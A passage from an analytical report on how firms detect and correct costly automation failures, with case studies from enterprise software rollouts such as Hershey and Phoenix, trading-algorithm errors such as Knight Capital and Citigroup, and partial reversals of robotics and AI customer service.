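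Most organisations run too few projects to learn the risk of large overruns from experience. If 11% of projects more than double in cost, a firm that runs ten has about one chance in three of never seeing it happen. The true risk is probably higher than these figures. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached shared their data, and those firms may be better managed than the rest. The sample also has no cancelled projects. The costs exclude operating the system afterwards, so a project that finished on budget would count as a success even if the firm then lost a season's sales.

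Consultants and trade surveys usually report much higher failure rates. Hitt and colleagues repeat an estimate that at least 90% of ERP projects finish late or over budget, and MIT Sloan Management Review cites studies in which 30% to 75% of new systems disappoint. Such a wide range probably reflects different definitions of failure. The 90% figure is also hard to reconcile with Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data, in which the median ERP project cost less than planned, although many of those projects may have been late.

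### Hershey, 1999

Kenneth Wolfe, chairman of the American chocolate maker Hershey Foods, told shareholders in the company's March 2000 *Proxy Statement* that its distribution system had already been under strain in 1998, after an acquisition and years of growth. The company nevertheless moved its orders, billing and shipping to new software in July 1999, at the start of its busiest months.

Hershey Foods then issued its first profit warning in a *Form 8-K* (1999), reported its quarterly accounts in a *Form 10-Q* (1999), issued a second warning in another *Form 8-K* (2000), and published Wolfe's next letter to shareholders in its *Proxy Statement and 2000 Annual Report to Stockholders* (2001).

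| Date | Event | Weeks since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 1999 | Hershey launches the order and shipping part of the system | 0 |
| 13 September 1999 | It admits that it cannot fill orders on time, and expects to be back on schedule by mid-to-late October | 10 |
| 3 October 1999 | The quarter ends with sales down 12% and profit down 19% on the year before | 13 |
| 28 December 1999 | It warns that retailers are ordering less, although service has improved | 25 |
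| 23 April 2000 | Easter, by which time Hershey has fixed the remaining faults | 42 |
| August 2000 | Its retail sales are growing as fast as the market again | About 58 |

Hershey quickly noticed the problem and traced it to the new system, because customers had placed orders, chocolate was piling up in warehouses, and the trouble had begun when the system did. The repair took most of the time. Managers expected the whole episode to last about 15 weeks, but the repair alone took 42. The damage also outlasted the fault, because retailers who had received incomplete deliveries for Halloween ordered less in December. Hershey had also been presenting its sales programmes for the first half of 2000 while deliveries were going wrong, and wary retailers bought less than it expected in that half-year.

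The cost is harder to establish because Hershey had sold its pasta business in January 1999, so the software did not cause the whole 12% fall in sales. Excluding pasta and a Russian business that Hershey had left, full-year sales fell by 2.8%, or $114 million, partly because of a slow start to the year. Profit for the quarter was $20 million lower than a year earlier. Hershey expected to spend $115 million to $120 million on the system, including the extra cost of fixing it.

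Hershey kept the system and repaired it. Sales in the third quarter of 2000 were $1,197 million, according to Just Food (2000), 12% more than in the quarter of the failure. But the company had also opened a new distribution centre and rebuilt another, which together more than doubled its shipping capacity in the eastern United States. Wolfe acknowledged that a shortage of loading docks had made the failure worse. The recovery therefore does not show how much of the original problem the software caused.

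### Nike, 2000 to 2001

Nike's failure was less visible at first, because its new software set production levels and shoe factories take months to deliver. Nike started installing the planning software, from the supplier i2, in 1999 on top of its old computer systems. According to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, court documents suggest that little went right before June 2000. The software forecast demand badly, and some production orders went to factories twice while others disappeared. The resulting shortages and surpluses reached shops months later.

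CNNfn's *Nike warns on 3Q* (2000) reported that in December 2000 Nike still expected its annual profit per share to grow by a mid-teens percentage. On 26 February 2001 Nike cut its third-quarter profit forecast from 50–55 cents a share to 34–38 cents, according to CNNfn's *Nike issues 3Q warning* (2001). Nike's chairman, Philip Knight, blamed weak American shoe sales and the new planning system, and said he believed the company had addressed the system's problems. Yet eWeek reported that Nike expected to need another six to nine months to fix the system. Nike (2001) then reported a quarterly profit of $97 million, down from $145 million a year earlier.

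Nike estimated that the software cost it $80 million to $100 million in sales. That figure may be too high, since a company with weak sales has a reason to blame its supplier. The supplier, i2, had the opposite incentive, and replied that Nike had modified the software heavily instead of adopting its built-in procedures. MIT Sloan Management Review pointed out that Nike had apparently tried to introduce too much too quickly, but did not settle the dispute. A firm can therefore agree that a deployment caused a loss and still learn the wrong lesson, if it blames the software for its own mistake in installing it.

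Excess inventory was still holding down Nike's profits in July 2001, according to Leatherbiz's *Nike ‘not a footwear company alone and by itself’* (2001). By March 2002, inventory had fallen by 5% in a year and profit had recovered much of its loss, according to AccessWDUN's *Nike earnings up 31 percent in third quarter* (2002). If the software launched in the first half of 2000, Nike took at most about two years to correct the problem. Outsiders can't date the correction more exactly because Nike's profits also depended on fashion, prices and advertising.

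Nike kept its plan to run its supply chain with shared software. CIO later reported that Nike had spent six years and $500 million on it, and had required employees to complete a full training course before using the new system. This care may not have been a lesson from the i2 failure, because Nike had begun its more patient work with SAP in 1999, before the failure became public. It evidently knew how to install software carefully but did not do so with i2. The benefits are disputed. A Nike executive said that the time needed to supply shoes had dropped from nine months to six, while an analyst at Wells Fargo said that retailers put it closer to nine.

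### National Grid, 2012

The utility company National Grid launched SAP software for its American operations on 5 November 2012, a week after Hurricane Sandy. Repair crews were working long overtime, which made the payroll unusually complicated. National Grid underpaid some employees and overpaid others, left about 15,000 supplier invoices unpaid, and took 43 days to close its monthly accounts instead of four.

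NorthStar, a consulting firm that audited National Grid for New York's utility regulator, put the cost of the repair at about $585 million, more than the original installation. The work took roughly two years. National Grid sued its main contractor, Wipro, in 2017, and Wipro paid $75 million the next year to settle the case without admitting fault. As at Nike, the customer and the supplier still disputed the cause long after everyone accepted that the rollout had failed.

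Hershey and National Grid both launched new business software at a time of unusual demand, when they had the least spare capacity to deal with mistakes. Hershey's experience had been public for thirteen years when National Grid launched.

### Phoenix and Birmingham

Public bodies do not lose customers when a rollout fails, so their failures are a poor test of whether markets correct mistakes. But auditors and inquiries publish detailed accounts of what went wrong, which makes these failures better for testing whether organizations learn from one another's mistakes.

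Canada's Phoenix payroll system had an unusually close precedent. In March 2010 the health department of Queensland, Australia, launched a payroll system that left staff underpaid, overpaid or not paid at all. IBM was the main contractor. In July 2013 a public inquiry put the likely cost at A$1.2 billion. Canada had also hired IBM, and launched Phoenix in two stages in February and April 2016 to pay about 290,000 federal employees.

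By the middle of 2017, more than 150,000 of those employees were waiting for corrections to their pay. Canada's Auditor General reported in 2018 that the executives in charge had been determined to stay on budget and on schedule. IBM had estimated that the system would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million, so the executives removed some functions and put off others. They also cancelled a pilot and went live without testing the system as a whole. Queensland had also launched its system with known defects and incomplete tests.

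Canada could not easily return to its old pay system because it had already cut hundreds of pay advisers' jobs, and the experienced staff who might have caught or corrected the errors by hand had gone. A Senate committee warned in 2018 that the unplanned costs could reach C$2.2 billion by 2023. The government was still using Phoenix in 2025, nine years after the launch, when it chose software from Dayforce to replace it.

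In April 2022 Birmingham City Council, one of the largest local authorities in Europe, replaced its SAP system with software from Oracle. The council had planned to change its procedures to suit the software, as i2 said Nike should have done, but it altered the software instead, including the part that matches payments with bank records. That part did not work properly, and staff had to sort out transactions by hand. The council struggled to produce reliable accounts, and in September 2023 it declared that it could not balance its budget, mainly because of equal-pay claims but partly because of the Oracle system.

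The original budget was about £19 million. By 2024 the council expected to spend £131 million and was preparing to install the system again with fewer alterations. It planned to launch in 2026, which would make the lag between the two launches about four years.

Birmingham's case is especially discouraging for learning from others' failures, because the council knew the lesson and had written it into its plan. Advice to adopt standard procedures is easy to accept at the start of a project but harder to follow once each department explains why its own procedure is essential. Firms may also have good reasons to keep their own procedures. Hitt and colleagues mention that Allied Waste, an American refuse company, abandoned SAP largely because its chief executive did not want to change the business to suit the software.

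### Repairs without general learning

On a favourable reading, these cases support the claim that firms correct costly mistakes. Hershey repaired its system in under ten months, and Nike and National Grid in about two years or less. None needed a regulator to point out the problem. Where the cause was in dispute, the company kept repairing the system while it argued with the supplier. By comparison, German firms that regretted offshoring often took two to four years just to realise that the project would not pay.

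The less favourable reading is that each organisation fixed its own system while others repeated the same errors. Managers cut tests to meet a date, launched at the busiest time of year, altered standard software or dismissed experienced staff too early. These errors span more than two decades, and business schools were teaching the Hershey and Nike cases for most of that time. Much of what American railway companies learned from each other's accidents came through an agency's recommendations or through regulation. No comparable body investigates private software failures, and public accounts of them often come from lawsuits in which each side blames the other.

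Both readings can be true, because a local fix can be fast while general learning is slow. The data of Flyvbjerg and colleagues are better evidence of how slow than a list of famous failures, which can gain a new disaster every few years even if disasters are becoming rarer. Their data also include ordinary projects, and the size of cost overruns showed no statistically detectable change over the 13 years covered. This is not conclusive, since organisations that improve may take on harder projects or set tighter budgets. But if organisations had been learning quickly from each other, overruns would probably have shrunk somewhat.

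The famous cases are also misleading about how fast firms learn. Hershey and Nike had strong brands and enough money to pay for a long repair, and as listed companies they had to explain their lower profits publicly. FoxMeyer, an American drug distributor with sales of several billion dollars, went bankrupt and blamed its SAP system in court. Geneva Steel filed for bankruptcy the day after its own system went live, so it is doubtful that the software was the cause. Private firms can fail without publishing anything, and an organisation may deny for years that its software is at fault, as the British Post Office did with its Horizon accounting system. The lags at Hershey and Nike are therefore evidence only about rich companies with visible failures, and smaller firms with hidden failures may take longer or never recover.

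## Trading algorithms that failed

A share trading firm can see its losses in dollars within seconds, whereas a retailer or a council may need months to find out what its new software has cost. The trading firm also bears most of the losses itself, and it can stop them by disconnecting a computer, without first rehiring staff. If their own losses reliably lead firms to correct bad automation, that should happen in share trading.

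Trading algorithms are programs that decide when to place an order, at what price or for how many shares. They are much less versatile than AI agents, but they also take actions that are hard to undo, and they act faster than anyone can check.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million after a technician failed to update one server. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

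Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its features, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anyone had switched it on.

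In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. Knight intended it to replace Power Peg and gave it the same on-switch. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the work. On that server, the switch still turned on Power Peg.

Power Peg processed 212 customer orders that morning, and Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

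Knight could have found the fault before the market opened. From 8:01, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held leftover positions from several systems, so they could not quickly trace the source. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse because Power Peg now ran on those servers too.

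| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden defect | 2005 | 1 August 2012 | 7 years |
| Faulty installation | 27 July 2012 or soon after | 1 August 2012 | Up to 5 days |
| Unread warnings | 8:01 | 9:30 | 89 minutes |
| Unwanted trading | 9:30 | About 10:15 | 45 minutes |
| Rescue by investors | 1 August 2012 | 6 August 2012 | 5 days |
| Merger | 1 August 2012 | 1 July 2013 | 11 months |
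| Penalty | 1 August 2012 | 16 October 2013 | 14 months |

Once money was at stake, it took only minutes to detect the fault. Looking for the cause probably took up most of the 45 minutes, and the technicians misidentified it at least once. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they searched while it went on trading. The loss works out at about $10 million for every minute of that search. Disconnecting the system first and investigating afterwards would have been far cheaper, and nobody would have needed to know the cause to do it.

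The seven years are harder to reconcile with the market argument, because the defect cost nothing in that time and Knight had no losses to learn from. Only a test could have revealed it, and Knight had little reason to test a feature it no longer used. An office runs a similar risk by leaving an AI agent with access to a payment tool the agent no longer needs.

A group of investors quickly rescued Knight, putting in $400 million for a majority stake. Knight merged with one of them, the trading firm Getco, the next summer. The existing shareholders lost most of their ownership because of an error that a second technician could have caught by checking one server.

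### A smaller loss nine months earlier

Knight also had an earlier chance to learn from a similar mistake. In October 2011 it used made-up data for a weekend test of its emergency systems. One trading desk was still using the data on Monday morning and sent out automatic price quotes based on it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

The firm limited that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after its first trade, and added the test data to a checklist. These repairs were sensible, but according to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The October and August errors had different technical causes, but in both cases Knight lacked an effective automatic check on orders before they reached the market.

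Knight had a $2 million limit on positions in the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in the first second. The main monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no automatic warning and lagged when trading was heavy.

### A rule that was already in force

A reader might take Knight for a failure in an unregulated business, which regulators then fixed. In fact the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), usually called the Market Access Rule or Rule 15c3-5, had applied to Knight for more than a year. The rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must have automatic controls that are "reasonably designed" to:

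- stop orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- stop orders whose price or size is clearly wrong, or that look like duplicates.

A broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Most of the requirements applied from 14 July 2011, but the SEC (2011) gave brokers until 30 November to comply with those on credit and capital limits, eight months before Knight failed.

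The rule required almost exactly the controls that Knight lacked. Before it took effect, Knight's compliance staff checked the firm's controls and concluded that they were good enough. But the staff had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that the rule required a different certification.

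This weakens the case for regulation as well as for markets. Knight had a strong financial reason and a legal duty to install an automatic stop, and it still had not installed one. Competition may partly explain why. In *Strengthening Equity Market Structure and Protecting Investors*, a speech given on the day of the vote, SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar (2010) pointed out that competition for speed had led firms to build trading systems with the least possible delay. Every check adds a little delay, so a firm that skips one gains an advantage every day, and the missing check may not cause a loss for years.

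Enforcement was also late. The $12 million penalty, which the SEC (2013) described as its first action under the rule, came 27 months after most of the rule took effect. Exchanges had acted sooner, and WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* mentions cases brought by Nasdaq in December 2011 and the Chicago Board Options Exchange in September 2012. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can hardly have added much to the firm's reasons to improve. It may have mattered more to other brokers, who could now read in detail what the SEC expected. The rule may also have prevented failures at other firms without anyone hearing about it.

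### The Flash Crash of 2010

Knight bore most of the losses from its mistake. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones. Two years earlier, the losses from a trading algorithm had spread much more widely.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that no economic news could explain this. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, concluded that one investor had set off the fall by selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor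 used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when other people traded more.

As buyers withdrew, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their 2:40 pm level. Trades closer to that level stood, so an investor who sold a share worth $40 at 2:40 for $17 did not get it back.

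Many of the losers were ordinary investors who had placed stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once its price falls to a chosen level. People use these orders to limit their losses, but that afternoon the orders sold their shares near the bottom. According to a summary by the brokerage Themis Trading, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said in her speech *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (2010) that the crash had triggered $2 billion of these orders and that, if the average price was 10% too low, investors had lost $200 million. The loss is a rough estimate because the 10% is an assumption. These investors had nothing to do with the algorithm and couldn't have corrected it.

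Regulators responded quickly. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the two agencies published preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September. In June, before the final report, the SEC and the brokers' self-regulator, FINRA, began a trial of circuit breakers, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. WatersTechnology reports that a trial of clearer rules for cancelling trades followed in September.

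Regulators could act so soon because a pause in trading works whatever caused the fall. A futures exchange had shown this during the crash, when its system stopped trading for five seconds and the price of the futures began to recover. Explaining the crash took much longer. In April 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing thousands of futures orders that he planned to cancel, some of them just before the crash. People were still arguing about the causes in 2016.

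More permanent rules took years. In April 2013 exchanges began replacing the first circuit breakers with price bands, which stop a share from trading too far from its recent average price. The SEC proposed Regulation SCI in March 2013 and adopted it in November 2014, four and a half years after the crash. The regulation sets standards for the computer systems of exchanges and some other trading venues. It did not apply to brokers in general, so it would not have covered most firms like Knight.

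Despite the new safeguards, trading was disrupted again on the morning of 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds fell far below the value of the shares they held. Encyclopedia.pub describes the post-2010 rules as inadequate that day. Circuit breakers limit how far a price can fall before people have time to think, but they don't stop a firm from sending the wrong order.

### Citigroup, 2022

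On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The following details come from the penalty decisions of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

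A data feed was down, so the screen used −1 as the unit price and displayed a value of minus 58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss most of them with a click. A second pop-up showed the value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

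Automatic limits stopped most of the order. They blocked $255 billion of the $444 billion before any selling began, and suspended another $163 billion while the algorithm was selling. The algorithm was selling the remaining $26 billion or so gradually over the day. The trader noticed the mistake while checking something else and cancelled the order after 14 minutes, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A European share index had fallen by just over 4%.

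The staff responsible for catching such errors failed to do so. A team covering for absent colleagues took no action on 284 alerts and searched the news to find out why prices were falling. Another team emailed them 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

| | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | Old code on one server | Number typed in the wrong box |
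| Missing safeguard | Automatic stop tied to the firm's limits | Limit on the total value of an order |
| Time until the firm stopped it | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Trading loss | Over $460 million | $48 million |
| Fines | $12 million | £61.6 million (about $78 million) |
| Time from error to fines | 14 months | 24 months |

Citigroup's New York desk had had the missing safeguard since May 2013, but its London desk, which did a similar job, went without it for nine years. Vicarious learning should be easiest between two desks in one company, where neither has a reason to hide its methods from the other. If a safeguard can take this long to spread within a bank, there is little reason to expect it to spread quickly between competitors.

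### Four incidents in four years

The typing error was not an isolated lapse. The PRA describes three earlier incidents in the same London business:

- In May 2018 staff bought 2 million shares for a client without setting a price limit, while the matching sale failed to go through. The firm lost $2.7 million.
- In November 2020 a software update applied clients' price limits to the firm's own trades by mistake. The loss was minor.
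- In May 2021 the firm sent about 600 orders a second for a single share, more than a million in all. A bug had switched off the control against duplicate orders after staff asked to remove a different check that they considered redundant.

Citigroup made specific repairs after the 2018 and 2020 incidents. In 2021 the exchange, rather than Citigroup, noticed the flood of orders. Citigroup put corrective measures in place within two days of completing its investigation. After the 2022 error it lowered the limit on each stock in an order from $2 billion to $250 million, and an outside reviewer agreed that it had acted to prevent a similar incident.

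These were mostly local fixes. The incidents had different causes, and the American airline study suggests that organisations learn most from varied failures. People inside and outside the firm had already drawn the general lesson. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that managers in Europe did not monitor traders who overrode warnings, and that mistaken orders could disrupt the market. The PRA criticised the firm's controls in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Citigroup agreed, drew up 59 remedial actions and completed many of them, but by May 2022 it had still not installed the key limit. It had long since detected the problem and identified the cause, but it was slow to carry out the repairs. It expected to complete the remaining ones by the end of 2025, more than seven years after the first incident.

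### Are trading errors becoming rarer?

The best evidence on whether and how fast firms learn would be an industry-wide count of mistaken orders per million sent, over many years. The enforcement notices and regulators' reviews do not provide one, because they describe individual failures and the quality of firms' controls. Counting fines would not help much either. The Citigroup case was the PRA's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator. The timing of that case reflects when the PRA chose to use its powers rather than when trading errors began.

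One firm's record is too short to show a trend. Suppose a firm that makes one serious error a year improves its controls and halves that rate. Over the next four years it would average two errors, but it would still have a 14% chance of at least four, the number expected at the old rate. Growth in trading can also hide an improvement, because a firm that halves its errors per order but sends twice as many orders will have as many errors as before.

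Regulators' reviews give indirect evidence of whether firms learn. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate automatic checks on orders before the orders reached the market, and the firms introduced new algorithms slowly, often with small trial trades. Their self-assessments had also improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018. But some firms ran unsophisticated tests, had out-of-date policies or had not decided who was responsible for a control. At some, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge them. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator required two firms to give formal assurances of improvement.

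European regulators reached a similar conclusion after a wider inspection in 2024, prompted by the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had automatic checks but that these were "not always robust". The briefing is not binding and came almost four years after the crash. In the United States, FINRA was still finding firms with unreasonable limits at the end of 2025, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

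It seems that basic safeguards are more common than in 2012, and that a large, well-funded firm can still lack an important one. Citigroup's automatic limits stopped about 94% of a mistaken order, while Knight had nothing that would stop its router. But these are only two cases, and regulators wrote about both because something had gone badly wrong. It is still unknown whether errors overall have become less frequent.

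### Losses, selection and rules

Firms probably stop an error and repair its immediate cause quickly mainly because they are losing money. Nobody had to order Knight to stop trading or Citigroup to fix its duplicate-order control. But the losses did little to make either firm look for similar faults elsewhere. After losing $7.5 million, Knight changed only one system and a checklist. Its later loss of $460 million would surely have led to more changes, but by then the owners had lost control of the company.

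Market selection acted faster on Knight than it usually does. Within a year the firm had new owners and had merged with a competitor, Getco. The merger would have improved the industry's controls only if Getco was better than Knight at preventing such errors, and Getco may have been more interested in Knight's customers. Citigroup's $48 million loss was too small for selection to have any effect. The bank made a profit of about $14.8 billion in 2022, so the loss was a little over one day's earnings.

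The effect of rules is hard to separate from that of losses, because every firm in the 2025 and 2026 reviews was subject to both. Citigroup's two desks belonged to the same bank and had similar reasons to avoid losses, but only the New York desk, in the country with the older rule, had the safeguard. This is only weak evidence that regulation made the difference, because London had had its own rules on algorithmic trading since 2018 and the desk there still lacked the safeguard four years later.

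The case for rules is clearest with circuit breakers. A single firm can limit its own orders, but it takes an exchange or regulator to pause the whole market when everyone is selling, so firms' losses alone would not have produced that remedy. For errors inside a firm, rules seem to have worked mainly by giving regulators a reason to keep asking about weaknesses that had not yet cost the firm much. That took years at Citigroup, but the fines eventually exceeded the trading loss.

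## Companies that undid automation, from car plants to AI

Most companies that automate a job and regret it need people to take the work back, whereas a trading firm can disconnect a faulty program without hiring anyone. The best-known examples come from car and shoe factories and, since 2024, from companies that relied on AI in customer service, engineering and software development. Nearly all of these companies kept most of the automation. The useful points to compare are what each company automated, what went wrong, who noticed, how long the change took, and what the company restored or kept.

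### Three factories

General Motors (GM), then the world's largest carmaker, spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s. It set up a robot company with the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc in 1982 and planned to have about 14,000 robots by 1990. Its showpiece plant, Detroit-Hamtramck, opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. In its first year the plant built cars at roughly half the planned rate, and journalists reported that robots painted each other instead of the cars.

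Faults like these were obvious to everyone in the plant, and GM cut its robot orders in 1986. It repaired Hamtramck instead of returning it to manual work, and the plant went on building cars for decades. A more general lesson was available in California, where GM had reopened a closed factory in Fremont in late 1984 as a joint venture with Toyota. The factory employed many of its old workers and used much less new technology than Hamtramck. James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos, who ran a worldwide study of car manufacturing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that Fremont needed about 19 hours of assembly labour per car, compared with 31 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. The difference came mainly from how Toyota organised the work, but GM's other plants were slow to adopt its methods.

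Tesla bought the Fremont factory in 2010 and later automated too much there. It started making the Model 3 at the factory in July 2017 and aimed for 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year, but made only about 2,400 in the entire fourth quarter. Robots struggled with soft or fiddly parts, and a complicated network of conveyors did not work. On 13 April 2018 Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla removed the conveyors, gave some of the robots' jobs to people and set up another assembly line in a tent. It made 5,000 cars in the last week of June, about a fifth of them in the tent.

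Tesla therefore took nine months to admit the problem and twelve to reach its target, even though it could track its output every week and had several hundred thousand customers waiting. It reversed only part of the automation. Robots still welded most of the car bodies, and Tesla told shareholders in May 2018 that it planned to automate the manual steps again later.

The German sportswear company Adidas closed its two robotised plants, in Ansbach in Bavaria and near Atlanta. It had opened these "Speedfactories" to make running shoes close to buyers, and hoped to produce up to a million pairs a year, or about 0.25% of its output of more than 400 million. In November 2019, two to three years after production began in Ansbach, it announced that it would close both plants by the following April and have two suppliers in Asia use some of the technology. It said this would make better use of the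 suppliers' capacity and allow more varied designs.

The closures did not bring back work for German or American shoemakers. Adidas had kept buying nearly all its shoes from Asia, so it could close the plants without having to rebuild anything. It did not publish accounts for them, and they may have been a reasonable experiment that did not pay, much like the small trials that Gans's model favours.

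### Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. After a month it announced that the assistant was handling two-thirds of customer chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. By its own figures, customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025, about fifteen months after the launch, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a human.

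The figure of 700 in many accounts of Klarna's reversal was an estimate of the assistant's workload, not a count of people fired and then rehired. Outside contractors employed many of the people who had been answering customers. Klarna did lay off about 700 employees in 2022, but that was before ChatGPT existed. The recruitment started as a small pilot, and Klarna kept the assistant. In November 2025 it estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 agents, so it was automating more after its supposed retreat than before. Klarna has not published the evidence that changed Siemiatkowski's mind, and the launch figures showed no sign of a problem.

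Commonwealth Bank, Australia's biggest bank, took only weeks to reverse its automation-related job cuts. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. According to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025), the bank said its spending on AI was making it easier and faster for customers to get help. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bot had supposedly reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

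The Finance Sector Union said in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the dispute over the job cuts to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. By 21 August, the bank had admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, had apologised, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank let the 45 workers stay in their jobs, move to others or leave with a payment.

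This is one of the fastest corrections on record for an AI deployment, but the bank's losses probably had little to do with it, since a few weeks of overtime would hardly show in its accounts. The bank gave way a few days before a tribunal hearing on 25 August, so the correction was only partly voluntary, even though the tribunal had not ruled. It was also cheap, because the 45 employees affected were fewer than one in 1,000 of the bank's staff and had not yet left. Campbell (2025), in *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*, put the planned cuts at 90 jobs, but the union and the bank described a reversal for only 45.

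The bank dropped the job cuts but did not announce that it was withdrawing the bot. The American Bazaar's *Companies reverse AI-driven layoffs as human workers return* (2026) attributes the extra calls to the bot, but the bank conceded only that workloads had increased. Calls can rise for many reasons, and the bank's mistake may have been to cut staff based on a few good weeks.

### Did Ford replace its engineers with AI?

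In June 2026 Ford executives told reporters that the company had brought in about 350 experienced engineers, whom colleagues call "gray beards", because its automated quality systems had disappointed. Other accounts soon added to this story. Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* described a straightforward swap of engineers for AI that Ford was now undoing. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, wrote that Ford had let veteran engineers go and put 350 of them back on quality in June.

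Ford's hiring of 350 "gray beard" engineers took three years. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* that the group included former Ford employees and people from its suppliers. Ford later told the website Motor1 that it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent" (Rosenholtz, *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*), so some of the 350 had never left.

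Ford did cut staff earlier, but it gave other reasons. When it eliminated about 3,000 salaried and contract jobs in August 2022, it blamed an uncompetitive cost structure in a memo to staff (TechYes, *Ford layoffs 3000 workers employees*). Chief executive Jim Farley complained that Ford needed 25% more engineers to do the same work (Bove, 2023, *Ford’s CEO is the new face of a more ‘efficient’ corporate America*). The cost explanation is easy to believe, and although a company might be reluctant to mention AI when it dismisses people, few had any reason to hide it in 2022.

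AI still played a part in the quality problem. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Poon also said the most experienced technicians had left before they could pass on what they knew to the automated systems. So Ford seems to have lost its experts mostly for reasons other than AI and then trusted automated checks to make up for them, which is an automation failure but not the one described in the headlines.

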